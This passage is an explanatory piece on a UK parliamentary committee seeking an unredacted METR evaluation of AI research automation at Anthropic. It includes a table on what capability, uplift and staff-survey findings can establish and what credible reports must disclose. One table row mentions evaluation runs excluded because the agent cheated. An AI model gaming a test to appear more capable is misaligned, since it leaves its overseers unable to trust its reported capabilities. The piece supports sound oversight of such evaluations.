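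A committee of the UK House of Commons has had less success in obtaining the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused its request in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic justifies the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers. That is a good reason not to publish the full report, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from a committee that has offered to keep it confidential.

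A committee would probably need technical advisers to use the report. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. Having a second team evaluate the same data would therefore be a better check than having more people read METR's analysis. If the two teams worked separately and reached similar estimates, outsiders could trust the figure more without seeing the evidence.

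### What each finding can support

| Finding | What it can establish | What it leaves open | What a credible report must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fails tasks much easier than a researcher's job | It can't yet replace the research staff | Whether it speeds them up | Scaffold, token budget, number of runs and every task tried |
| The agent passes nearly all of those tasks | The test can no longer rule out replacement | Whether the agent could replace anyone | The highest possible score, and any runs excluded for cheating |
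| The agent's work passes automated checks | The core of the work is often right | How much human time it saves | The share that reviewers would accept unchanged, and the time needed to fix the rest |
| A trial finds an uplift near 1x | AI helped little with the tasks in the trial | Uplift on the tasks and people missing from it | Refusals, withheld tasks and dropouts in each condition |
| A trial finds a large uplift | AI speeds up those tasks | Whether the company's models improve faster | The models compared, the dates, who chose the tasks, and the confidence interval |
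| Staff report a large uplift | They believe AI helps them a lot | The true size of the uplift | The exact question, the response rate and all the answers |
| Capability scores rise faster than before | Progress has accelerated on tasks that tests can score | How much of the acceleration AI caused | When staff got each model, growth in computing power, and results from other reasonable trend lines |
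| An outside evaluator agrees with the company | Someone else has examined the evidence | Whether a second team would agree | What the evaluator asked for and didn't get, which redactions mattered, and who paid |
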